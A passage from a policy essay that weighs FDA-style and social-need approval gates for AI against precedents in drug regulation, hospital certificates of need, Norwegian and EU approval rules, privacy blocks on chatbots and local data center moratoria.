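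If they are right, the tests would have failed to protect Americans, and the delay worked only because the drug was already in use in Germany and Australia, where doctors were discovering what it did. An American gate on an American AI model might keep the model from every country, and then no other country would learn about its effects during the delay.

The gate also didn't cover testing. The American company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely run trials, and at least 17 American children were born with defects. The 1962 law therefore also tightened control of trials. Amodei's November plan similarly extended its controls from deployment to training and internal use.

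Withdrawals give a rough measure of how often regulators approve a drug they shouldn't have. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and it cites a US figure of 16 out of 548, or 2.9%. The true rate of mistaken approvals is probably higher, because a harmful drug can stay on sale with a stronger warning.

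In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the opposite mistake, keeping effective drugs off the market. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Peltzman compared what consumers gained from having fewer ineffective drugs on sale with what they lost when effective ones never arrived. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, reports that he put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death. He also found that the law hadn't reduced the share of new drugs that didn't work.

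Critics doubt that the law caused the whole decline. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which hadn't adopted the American rule, though the drop there was smaller. Some economists thought the number of important new drugs might not have fallen, even though the total did. Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's review of drugs it had approved before 1962. By 1984, the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, about 30%, to be ineffective.

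*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, argues that delays in drug approval kill people, and gives the beta-blocker propranolol as an example. The FDA first approved the drug in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and, according to the essay, took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The delays were real, but estimates of deaths from such delays are weak, as Carpenter and Ting warned.

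Drug reviews are much faster now. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, when 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first, and that the median is now 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs, with about 70% of new medicines approved first in the United States. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the current system, but independent researchers (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, 2020) also find that review times fell, from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017.

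Yet the total time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years, so testing must have taken longer. An agency regulating AI could hire many fast reviewers and still face long delays if the evidence took years to collect.

Testing can also speed up in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic analysis, credits the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. The vaccine makers still ran randomized trials with tens of thousands of people, but saved time by overlapping the phases and starting production before they had the results.

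### User fees and deadlines

Since 1992, Congress has funded faster drug reviews partly through fees on the companies that apply. Darrow and colleagues found that these fees rose from an average of $66 million a year in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017. By 2018, the fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs.

A company pays its fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't buy a favorable decision. The industry gains influence mainly when the fee program is renewed every five years. Meyers West and Kak report that the FDA negotiates the terms with the companies, reports to them on whether it met its deadlines, and meets with the companies far more often than with the public. The current program expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA has published a proposed agreement for 2028–2032, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.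 If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose most of the money for its reviewers.

In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, which may have made some approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group, but withdrawals are so rare that this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later "black box" warning, the agency's strongest, were 4.4 times as high. FDA staff disputed the data, but a 2012 analysis by Carpenter and different colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

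This matters for AI because a deadline is the obvious way to stop a societal gate from staying closed forever. A minister with a week left and an unfinished study might approve the system just to meet the deadline.

The evidence behind approvals has also become thinner. Darrow and colleagues found that 80.6% of new approvals in 1995–1997 rested on at least two pivotal trials (the main trials meant to prove that a drug works), compared with only 52.8% in 2015–2017. The FDA has also accepted more surrogate measures, which stand in for a benefit to patients. MPR News' *FDA approves drugs faster than ever but relies on weaker evidence* (2020) explains that a cancer drug, for example, might be judged on whether it shrinks tumors instead of whether patients live longer.

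The industry wanted faster approvals, but so did many patients, including the AIDS activists who pressed the agency in the years before the fees began. Drugs for rare diseases, which are harder to test in two large trials, also rose from 18% of approvals in 1984–1995 to 41% in 2008–2018. So although the trend toward less evidence is clear, it is much harder to show that it went against the public interest, as Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

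### Reviewers' careers and aducanumab

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors, used LinkedIn and other public sources to follow 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs from 2001 through 2010. Of the 26 who left, 15 later worked or consulted for the industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Mezher (2016) reports in *FDA and the Public Interest* that Bien and Prasad thought the move to industry "logical" but asked whether such regulators always act in the public interest.

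Prasad feared that the prospect of an industry job might make reviewers more agreeable. But the study found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*, and didn't test whether reviewers who later joined the industry had approved more drugs than their colleagues. This problem would probably be worse at an AI agency, because few people outside the large developers know how to test a frontier model.

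The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, looks more like capture. Biogen stopped both phase 3 trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. It later reported that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, though not in the other. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the evidence wasn't enough to show the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, relying on a surrogate measure, the removal of protein deposits from the brain. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

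A congressional investigation later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over twelve months. The two had also written the advisers' briefing document together. This evidence comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the advisers' vote provides a benchmark and the company's involvement is documented. But patient groups had also pressed for approval, and officials may have believed that removing the deposits would help.

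Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, limited the damage by refusing to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Meyers West and Kak call doctors and insurers a second line of defense when the FDA's review isn't rigorous enough, and say that AI has few equivalents. For example, an employer that buys an AI system to cut its payroll has little reason to protect its clerks.

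### Reputation as protection

Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power comes largely from its reputation among doctors, patients, companies and members of Congress. Officials resist pressure to approve a bad drug because a scandal would damage that reputation. Drug makers also benefit from the reputation, since FDA approval helps sell a drug only if doctors trust the approval. But concern for reputation can also make officials too cautious, as when Henry Miller's supervisor refused to sign the quick approval of insulin.

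Recent turmoil at the FDA puts that protection at risk. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned earlier in 2026, and in November the White House withdrew a nominee to replace him. At the end of that month, Sara Brenner became the second acting head since May (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The first, Kyle Diamantas, had backed away from policies that Makary issued in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*), and companies can't plan eight years of trials around rules that change this quickly.

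The FDA has begun to consider jobs and price when deciding who gets a fast review. In 2025, it introduced vouchers that promised a decision within one to two months, and officials could award them to companies for making drugs in the United States or lowering prices. Drugs still had to be safe and effective to be approved, but the vouchers gave officials a way to reward companies that pleased the government. The Cato Institute (2026) cites political interference at the FDA to support its warning about retaliation by an AI agency.

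### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Meyers West and Kak collect several proposals for drug-style licensing. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. He also proposed that models pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether they can copy themselves. The same year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested government licenses for deploying frontier models widely, and possibly for developing them.

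*Certified Safe* (2024) also supports approval regulation, but recommends work that governments should seriously pursue before applying such regulation to frontier models. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* counts labor disruption, as well as dangerous capabilities, among AI's risks. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose licensing and predict that it would lead to technological stagnation.

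On May 6, 2026, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). According to Tech Policy Press, David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, replied that Chinese and other models were the bigger danger, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

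The June order created only a voluntary 30-day review and gave the government no authority to approve or block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In July, weeks after the government forced Fable 5 off the market, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

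Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September the government still hadn't published the framework for these reviews, and that mainly large companies had seen it. A small drug company can at least read the FDA's requirements. Secrecy helps incumbents whether or not they asked for it, so it doesn't prove capture, but it would make capture very hard to detect.

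### The trial, the stated use and the control group

Drug-style approval suits AI products that do one thing. By May 2024, the FDA had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. A program that looks for tumors in X-rays has a stated use, and researchers can compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. Meyers West and Kak also think the approach fits applications better than general models, whose developers seldom make specific, testable claims.

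The maker of a general chatbot could state an intended use, but customers would ignore it and use the chatbot almost entirely for other purposes. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, though less often. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that such uses made up about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs.

Regulators worried about dangerous capabilities can find substitutes for parts of drug approval, as in the hypothetical biological-weapons gate. A defined misuse replaces the drug's stated use, an experiment replaces the clinical trial, and novices with only a search engine are the control group. The results may be ambiguous, as in Anthropic's wet-lab trial, but the comparison still measures something the model adds.

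Drug trials test a drug for a stated use. A regulator who asks whether an AI model will displace workers has no such use to test, because the answer depends on which tasks employers give the model. The trial would have to last until employers had reorganized their work, perhaps long after better models had replaced this one. A control group would also be hard to find. In most drug trials, one patient's pill doesn't affect other patients, but firms that use AI compete with firms that don't, so the model can affect both groups.

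Suppose 200 similar insurers employ 400 clerks each. The regulator gives a random half of them an AI system that cuts the number of clerks needed per claim by 20%. These insurers lower their prices and take 10% of the other insurers' business. They end up with 400 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 352 clerks each, while the insurers in the control group have 400 × 0.9 = 360 each, so the trial shows a difference of eight clerks. Once every insurer has the system, none can take business this way, and each needs only 320 clerks. The true loss is 80 clerks per insurer, ten times what the trial showed.

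The regulator could reduce this problem by giving the system to whole regions instead of single firms, but many insurers operate nationally, and clerks can move or work remotely. The trial would also have to follow clerks who left to find out whether they got other jobs.

Even an accurate count of lost jobs wouldn't settle whether to approve an AI system for office work. FDA reviewers weigh risks and benefits mostly for the same patients, so a drug that prevents 100 heart attacks and causes two is easy to approve. When an insurer uses office AI, the company and its customers gain while its clerks lose, and no trial can determine how many lost jobs cheaper insurance would justify.

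## What happened when approval depended on social or economic need

Some governments have refused to approve hospitals, drugs and crops that they had not found unsafe, because officials thought society didn't need them or would be worse off with them. These tests of social or economic need are the closest precedents for an AI deployment gate tied to a societal question, and some were used for decades.

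### Certificates of need for American hospitals

In 35 US states and Washington, D.C., some health care providers must get a certificate of need before they open or expand. New York passed the first law requiring one in 1964, and nearly every state had such a law by the early 1980s, after Congress passed a law threatening to penalize states that didn't. At the time, insurers and public programs often paid hospitals whatever a treatment had cost, so a hospital could buy a machine it rarely used and pass on the cost. Legislators hoped to prevent this waste by limiting supply. Congress repealed the federal law in 1986, but most states kept theirs.

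A provider has to apply if its project costs more than a set amount, such as $7.5 million in Maine, or involves certain services or equipment. It must convince state officials that the community needs the project. Cavanaugh (2026), in *CON Quarterly*, points out that officials mainly judge need rather than the provider's qualifications or safety record. Competitors can object that they already meet the need. If the state refuses, the provider can't open, and a state can usually revoke the license of one that opens anyway.

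Cavanaugh works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against these laws. She represented Nepali immigrants whom Kentucky had stopped from opening a home health agency. They wanted to care for patients in their own language, a need that a count of existing agencies would not measure. A federal appeals court upheld Kentucky's law in 2022.

### What 90 studies found

In *Certificate of need laws*, Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 studies and other sources on the laws' effects. They concluded that the laws probably don't change total health spending, because any savings in hospitals seem to be offset elsewhere. Nine studies found that the laws improved access to care, two found no effect and sixteen found that the laws made access worse. But these studies measured different things, from travel time to the amount of free care.

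The evidence on quality is mostly about heart surgery, where limiting the number of hospitals might help because surgeons who operate more often tend to get better results. Three studies found that the laws reduced deaths, five found no effect and three found an increase. Among older bypass patients, Conover and Bailey's averages ranged from 7.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 in states with strict laws to 4.9 more in states with looser ones.

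They put the laws' costs in 2008 at $3.9 billion and the benefits at $3.6 billion, a net loss of about $300 million, or roughly 0.01% of US health spending. Yet they also estimated a 54% chance that the benefits exceeded the costs. They still estimated a net loss overall because the possible losses were larger than the possible gains, with a 90% range from a net gain of $3.6 billion to a net loss of $6 billion. So more than 40 years after the first law, researchers still couldn't tell whether this gate's benefits exceeded its costs.

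Conover and Bailey's search of the research databases stopped in 2010. Cavanaugh cites newer work by Matthew Mitchell and Steve Slivinski, who found that investment in new Florida hospitals was $1.5 billion higher in the four years after a major reform than in the four years before. Florida's population was also growing. The increase is still good evidence that the law had been holding back construction, but it doesn't show that care became cheaper or better.

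### Rivals' objections and the case for protecting hospitals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has long urged states to repeal or narrow certificate-of-need (CON) laws. In a letter to a Tennessee legislator, the FTC (2026) says that existing providers can use these laws to block or delay competitors. It gives the example of Ballad Health, which two hospital systems formed in 2018 after Tennessee approved their merger in return for state supervision. FTC staff had warned that the merged company would have "every incentive to oppose potential entrants' CON applications." Tennessee barred Ballad from opposing such applications but later dropped the condition.

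This comes close to capture. The original condition provides a benchmark, and the change gave Ballad a way to keep out competitors. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, someone would also have to show that Ballad sought the change and helped bring it about.

Defenders reply that hospitals need some protection because they use profitable services to pay for unprofitable ones. Suppose a hospital makes $10 million a year from surgery and loses $8 million on emergency care and patients who can't pay. If a new surgical center takes half the surgery profits, the hospital goes from a $2 million surplus to a $3 million loss and may close its emergency room. An adviser to Hawaii's governor made this argument in 2026 against a bill to exempt surgical centers, according to *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026), an article from HFMA, an association of health care finance professionals.

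The argument is reasonable, but under this arrangement surgery patients pay for other people's care through higher prices, and nothing guarantees that a protected hospital will spend the money that way, although most states did require some care for the poor by 1994. The argument about rural care is weaker. A Tennessee senator who represents a rural area said the law wasn't keeping hospitals away from such places and that repealing it wouldn't attract them.

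In April 2026, Tennessee passed a law that will end the need test for most acute care hospitals in 2030. New hospitals will instead need a license that requires them to treat patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and to provide as much charity care as similar hospitals. Hospitals were split on repeal. HFMA's *Federal scoring system spurs state action on certificate-of-need laws* (2026) reports that the state hospital association predicted a 2025 repeal bill would cause closures. The association was neutral on the 2026 bill. The chief executive of HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company based in Nashville, has pushed for repeal. The federal government has also encouraged repeal by favoring states that loosen their laws when it distributes $50 billion in rural health grants.

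### Norway's need clause for drugs

From 1941 until the 1990s, Norway approved a drug only if it was "medically justified and needed." Hobæk and Lie's archival study *Less Is More* (2019) found that the law never defined need. The health director decided each case after consulting a council of doctors and pharmacists, and from 1964 shared the decision with a five-member board.

Norwegian officials made the vague word "need" usable by comparing each new drug with those already on sale. They normally allowed only a few brands of the same drug, but a cheaper one usually counted as needed. They were stricter with antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. A new antibiotic had to be clearly the best choice in some situation. By 1971, Norway had approved three cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that act against many kinds of bacteria. By 1979, it had refused at least ten more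 for lack of need. In some years, lack of need accounted for more than half of all drug refusals.

A company couldn't appeal on the merits. Karl Evang, the health director until 1972, argued that the board already had the country's best experts, so nobody was better qualified to overrule it. But in one case the board offered to reconsider a refusal if the company cut its price. Doctors could apply to use an unapproved drug for a particular patient, and often did, which probably helps explain why so few of them protested.

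In the late 1980s, Norway had about 2,000 brands of drugs on the market, compared with about 11,000 in West Germany. Norway also has little antibiotic resistance. Hobæk and Lie partly credit the need clause for this, because it kept doctors from getting used to prescribing new antibiotics. However, Sweden also has little resistance and had no such clause, and Norway restricted how doctors could prescribe even the antibiotics it approved.

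Norway gave up the clause to join the European common market under an agreement it signed in 1992. The number of drugs increased, but not by as much as the clause's supporters had feared. In *An antibiotic's journey from marketing authorization to use, Norway*, Årdal, Blix and colleagues (2017) examined nine new antibiotics approved between 2005 and 2015, and describe a practice of leaving such drugs unused. So Norway can now limit the use of antibiotics without keeping them off the market, although habits that doctors formed under the old rule may make this easier. Årdal and colleagues warn that when new antibiotics go unused, companies also learn that there is little money in developing them.

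The clause was workable, but neither companies nor the public could see how officials reached their decisions. In 1965, the board banned private meetings with drug companies, which reduced one risk of regulatory capture. Outsiders would still have found it hard to tell whether officials had favored a particular company.

### Norway's Gene Technology Act

In 1993, Norway passed a law with a broader need test for genetically modified organisms. When the environment ministry decides whether to allow one, it must give "considerable weight" to whether the organism will benefit society and promote sustainable development. An advisory board of scientists and interest groups asks whether there is demand for the product, whether it would help solve a social problem, and whether it is significantly better than products already on the market.

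Roger's *In the Public Interest?* reports that the board had found that the organisms it assessed were not needed. Some crops resisted pests that weren't a problem in Norway. The board considered a modified potato unnecessary because ordinary breeding had already produced the same trait.

Yet by 2015 the ministry had never refused an organism on social grounds alone. Norway had rejected ten organisms that the European Union had approved, but mostly for safety reasons. The ministry also allowed imports of eleven kinds of modified carnations that the board considered useless, because they posed no risk. As of 2022, these flowers were still the only modified plants Norway had authorized, according to *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries?*

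The board's finding was only advice, so the ministry could still treat a harmless flower differently from a crop it considered risky. If the finding had been binding, the law would have been close to a ban. The test may have had a larger effect by discouraging companies from applying, but Norway's small market and strong public opposition would also have discouraged them.

### The milk hormone that Europe never approved

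Bovine somatotropin (BST) is a hormone that makes cows give more milk. When the American company Monsanto tried to sell a synthetic version in Europe, opponents feared it would ruin small family farms. The European Community was also trying to limit milk production. Veterinary drugs already had to pass tests of quality, safety and effectiveness, so critics called the demand for social or economic justification a "fourth hurdle."

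The Community's ministers imposed a moratorium in 1990 and, according to BioWorld, extended it through 1993 because of a report on the hormone's economic effects. The EU's committee on veterinary medicines approved the product in 1993, but the ministers extended the moratorium again, to the end of 1999. A British minister told Parliament that the European Commission accepted that milk from treated cows posed no risk to people (Hansard, 1996).

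The second extension allowed countries to run limited tests to inform ministers' final decision. By May 1999, Britain was running none, as Hansard's *bovine somatotropin* shows. The Commission never received information about any such test, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(1999)544*. Nobody had to do the research, so the chance that delay would produce an answer (*q* in the earlier model) was close to zero.

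In December 1999, the ministers banned the hormone permanently on animal welfare grounds. *The regulation of rbST* describes how the official reasons had changed over the years from milk policy to consumers' fears to cancer. Monsanto could answer one objection and then face another, but that doesn't make the last objection wrong. CORDIS's *BST-usage causes public health concern* reports that by March 1999, EU scientists had advised against the hormone to protect the cows, and a scientific committee had warned of a possible risk to public health.

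The stated reason may also not have been the most important one. In *The future of bovine somatotropin in the European Union* (1996), van Berkum, Bijman and colleagues had expected public attitudes and the economic effects on dairy farming to decide the matter.

### Crop bans that need no reason

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) lets a country ban the cultivation of a genetically modified crop that the EU has approved as safe. The country can, without giving a reason, ask for the approval to exclude its territory, and the exclusion takes effect if the company doesn't object within 30 days. If the company objects, the country can still impose a ban that is proportionate and based on compelling grounds, which can include "socioeconomic impacts." The country must send the Commission a draft of the ban and wait 75 days before adopting it, and the ban can't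 contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk.

Many countries used the no-reasons procedure to ban MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, and its maker didn't object. An Italian farmer who planted it anyway had to destroy his crop and pay a fine. He challenged the ban, but in *Agriculture* (2026) the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the procedure, partly because the company had tacitly agreed. Those countries therefore never had to prove social or economic harm.

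Roger objects that this approach "privatizes the final decision" and avoids a public debate about what society needs. The approach is quick, because a company has little reason to fight for a market where most people don't want its product, and a government doesn't have to defend a contested forecast in court. But the farmers who want the crop have no say in the company's choice.

### Why some tests led to decisions and others to a standing veto

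| Rule | Who decided | What an applicant could do about a refusal | Who gained from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates of need | State officials | Show unmet demand, which competitors could dispute | Existing hospitals, and perhaps the poor patients they treat |
| Norway's need clause | The health director, later with a board | Cut the price or show a clear advantage | Makers of older drugs, and the public if resistance spread more slowly |
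| Gene Technology Act | The environment ministry, with advice from a board | Persuade the ministry that the product was harmless | Opponents of modified crops |
| BST moratorium | National ministers | Nothing that would guarantee approval | Small dairy farms, and the cows |
| EU crop bans | National governments | Object within 30 days, so that the government has to give reasons | Governments whose voters opposed the crops |

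Norway's need test for drugs was workable even though the law didn't define need precisely. It helped that officials could compare a new drug with the drugs already on sale, and that a company knew roughly what would change a refusal. No study could have obliged the ministers to approve BST, because they had never said how much harm to farms or to consumer confidence they would accept.

A test could be workable and still be captured by existing firms. State officials regularly decide whether an area needs another hospital, but the law invites existing hospitals to argue about whether a competitor should open. Norway's board also heard from companies, but it didn't treat the makers of older drugs as parties to the case. An AI law could likewise let rival developers and unions submit evidence without letting them delay the decision.

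However, the most workable tests were based on whether customers needed the product, which is the wrong criterion for a jobs gate. An AI system that processes insurance claims at half the usual cost would easily pass Norway's drug test because it is cheaper than existing options, but it would also put clerks out of work. To protect them, officials would have to weigh harm to people who aren't customers, as the ministers did with BST, the case that stayed unresolved longest.

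Tennessee's new hospital license offers a way around this problem. The state will require a new hospital to provide some care for the poor, instead of asking whether the hospital would hurt that care. A similar AI law could let an insurer install the system if the insurer paid for wage insurance for the clerks it let go. Officials could check that before the system went into use, without predicting how many clerks would lose their jobs.

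### Hospitals stay put and software doesn't

A state can easily stop someone from building a hospital it hasn't approved. Norway's need test for drugs was also easier to enforce because the state had a monopoly on wholesale drugs, which Parliament created in 1953. Once people can download software, the state has no comparable point of control. If Norway barred AI for office work, a Norwegian insurer could send its claims to a company abroad that used it, and the insurer's clerks would still lose their jobs.

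The European crop rules have the same gap, since a country that bans growing a modified crop must still allow imports of the harvest. Closing the gap could create legal problems. The Court of Justice found that Italy's ban on growing modified maize didn't restrict the free movement of goods, because people could still import and buy products containing it. A country that also blocked foreign AI services couldn't rely on that argument. Norway had to give up its need test for drugs to join the common market.

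## AI bans and pauses already tied to privacy, energy or jobs

Regulators have blocked or delayed AI services over privacy, and governments have held back data centers over electricity and water. Concern about jobs has produced many proposals, but the strongest rules in force are in union contracts. These cases show whether a gate stopped or delayed anything, and whether anyone answered the question that led to it.

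### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists further objections, including ChatGPT's false statements about people and the lack of an age check on a service for users over 13. The regulator also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data.

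The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national regulator limit or ban data processing. Italy's regulator, the Garante, used an emergency procedure to do so before it had finished investigating. The order applied to data rather than the model, but ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

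Twelve days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the conditions for lifting the restriction and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet most of them. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training, offer a way to correct or delete false information, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. It told the regulator that it couldn't yet correct what the model had learned about a person, so it offered deletion instead.

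The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. More Italians also used tools that hide a user's location, so some of the recovery probably came from programmers getting around the block.

The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, could check most of its conditions by looking at the website. It was harder to determine whether OpenAI had trained the model lawfully, and the Garante left that question to its investigation. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training on users' data without an adequate legal basis and for not telling people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025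 and annulled it a year later.

PPC Land reports that the court decided the case almost entirely on procedure, ruling that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI. OpenAI had no office in the EU when ChatGPT came out, so any national regulator could act against it. It later set up a European base in Ireland, and the GDPR gives the lead role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main base. Three years after the block, Italians had an age check and an objection form but no ruling on whether the training was lawful.

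### DeepSeek and Meta

On January 30, 2025, the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. The regulator had asked what data DeepSeek collected and where it stored the data, and the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone could still run the models on other companies' servers.

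South Korea had more success with DeepSeek. The company suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator found that it was sending users' data abroad without proper consent. The app returned in late April with a revised privacy policy and a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training. DeepSeek may have complied because it thought the Korean market was worth the trouble, or because Korea's demands were easier to meet.

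In June 2024, Meta was about to start training its models on public posts by adults in Europe when Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, asked it to wait. Meta agreed without being ordered to and also held back its AI assistant, arguing that the product would be second-rate without European data.

Nine months later, in March 2025, Meta launched a more limited assistant in the EU that had not been trained on European users' data. Meta began training on that data in May, after giving people more notice and making it easier to object. By then, Europe's privacy regulators had issued a joint opinion, requested by Ireland, that a company could sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" to train a model on personal data. The company has to show in each case that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. A few days before Meta's training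 began, a German court refused to stop it.

That was a better answer than the one Italy got. But the delay to the assistant was partly Meta's choice, because the regulator had objected to the training, and the version Meta eventually launched didn't depend on that training.

### Prior consultation under Article 36

The GDPR also contains a gate that can block a service before it starts. A company must first assess any data processing that is likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment shows the risk would be high without measures to reduce it, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before going ahead.

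The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the law, and can take another six weeks in complex cases. It can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. An AI developer that submitted a complete file would therefore usually have an answer within 14 weeks. The regulator can also use its ordinary powers, including a ban.

The consultation requirement is weak because the company assesses the risk itself. If it concludes that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, regulators generally accept that it need not consult them. For example, a developer might find that its chatbot could reveal people's phone numbers, add a filter, rate the remaining risk as moderate and launch. The regulator may first hear of the problem when the filter fails. Italy acted against both ChatGPT and DeepSeek after the services were in use.

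Regulators can still delay or change a launch informally. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after the Irish regulator said it hadn't received an assessment, and launched Bard there a month later with added privacy controls.

### Hundreds of local pauses

Data center moratoria are far more common than bans on AI services. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) identified 222 local moratoria in 30 US states by April 2026. Most targeted data centers, and the rest applied to solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage. The accompanying database (*Moratorium Nation*, 2026) lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded.

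Local governments passed 173 data center moratoria in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to a chart based on Bommarito's data in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Davis and Olson put the total at more than 300 by the end of October. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) gives a much higher figure for earlier that month, probably because the counting methods differ. By November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and favored tighter control in 46, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

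Local governments use their land-use powers, usually to stop accepting applications for about a year while they write new rules. Their reasons include noise, water, diesel generators and electric bills. Only about a fifth of the texts that Bommarito analyzed mention AI computing. He also found that 59% don't define what they are pausing and 77% contain no exemptions, which invites lawsuits. About 65% state an intention to study the matter, but only 9% mention assessing the electric grid.

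These pauses have held back little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and estimated in October that moratoria would probably delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts (about 11%) planned in the areas the moratoria cover. The estimate leaves out a state pause in Texas. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the exposed projects were already protected or wouldn't need the blocked approval until after the pause ended.

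The estimate covers only projects that developers had already announced, so it leaves out any that a moratorium deterred them from proposing. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives a figure less reassuring for the industry, an estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects for August 2026. But Bommarito traces the same number to a report on early 2025, before most of the moratoria existed.

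### East Wenatchee and DeKalb County

In March 2018, East Wenatchee, a small city in Washington State, adopted interim limits on cryptocurrency mining and other data processing because companies were asking for more electricity than the local utility could plan for. The city also feared fires. It held public workshops, consulted the utility and extended the limits once, for a year. In 2019 it replaced them with permanent conditions that a builder could meet, which cover location and noise and require a check that the utility has enough capacity.

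In DeKalb County, Georgia, the same process has stalled. In July 2025, after a developer proposed a million-square-foot campus, the county paused data center applications for 100 days. It extended the pause twice, to June 2026, while staff drafted rules for five classes of data center. On June 9, commissioners voted 5–2 to extend it again, to September 30, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026). Two weeks later they unanimously rejected the latest draft, which would have raised the minimum distance between data centers and homes from 500 to 750 feet. Earlier that day they had voted to postpone the decision until August, Williams (2026) reports in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers*.

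After almost a year of study, the county had no new rules. The delay may have suited residents who wanted no data center at all, since each extension kept data centers out without a vote to ban them.

Other Georgia governments moved faster. Social Circle began a 90-day pause in September 2025, extended it once, and in January 2026 began requiring a special permit for data centers. Douglas and Troup counties appear to have let their pauses expire without adopting rules.

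### State pauses

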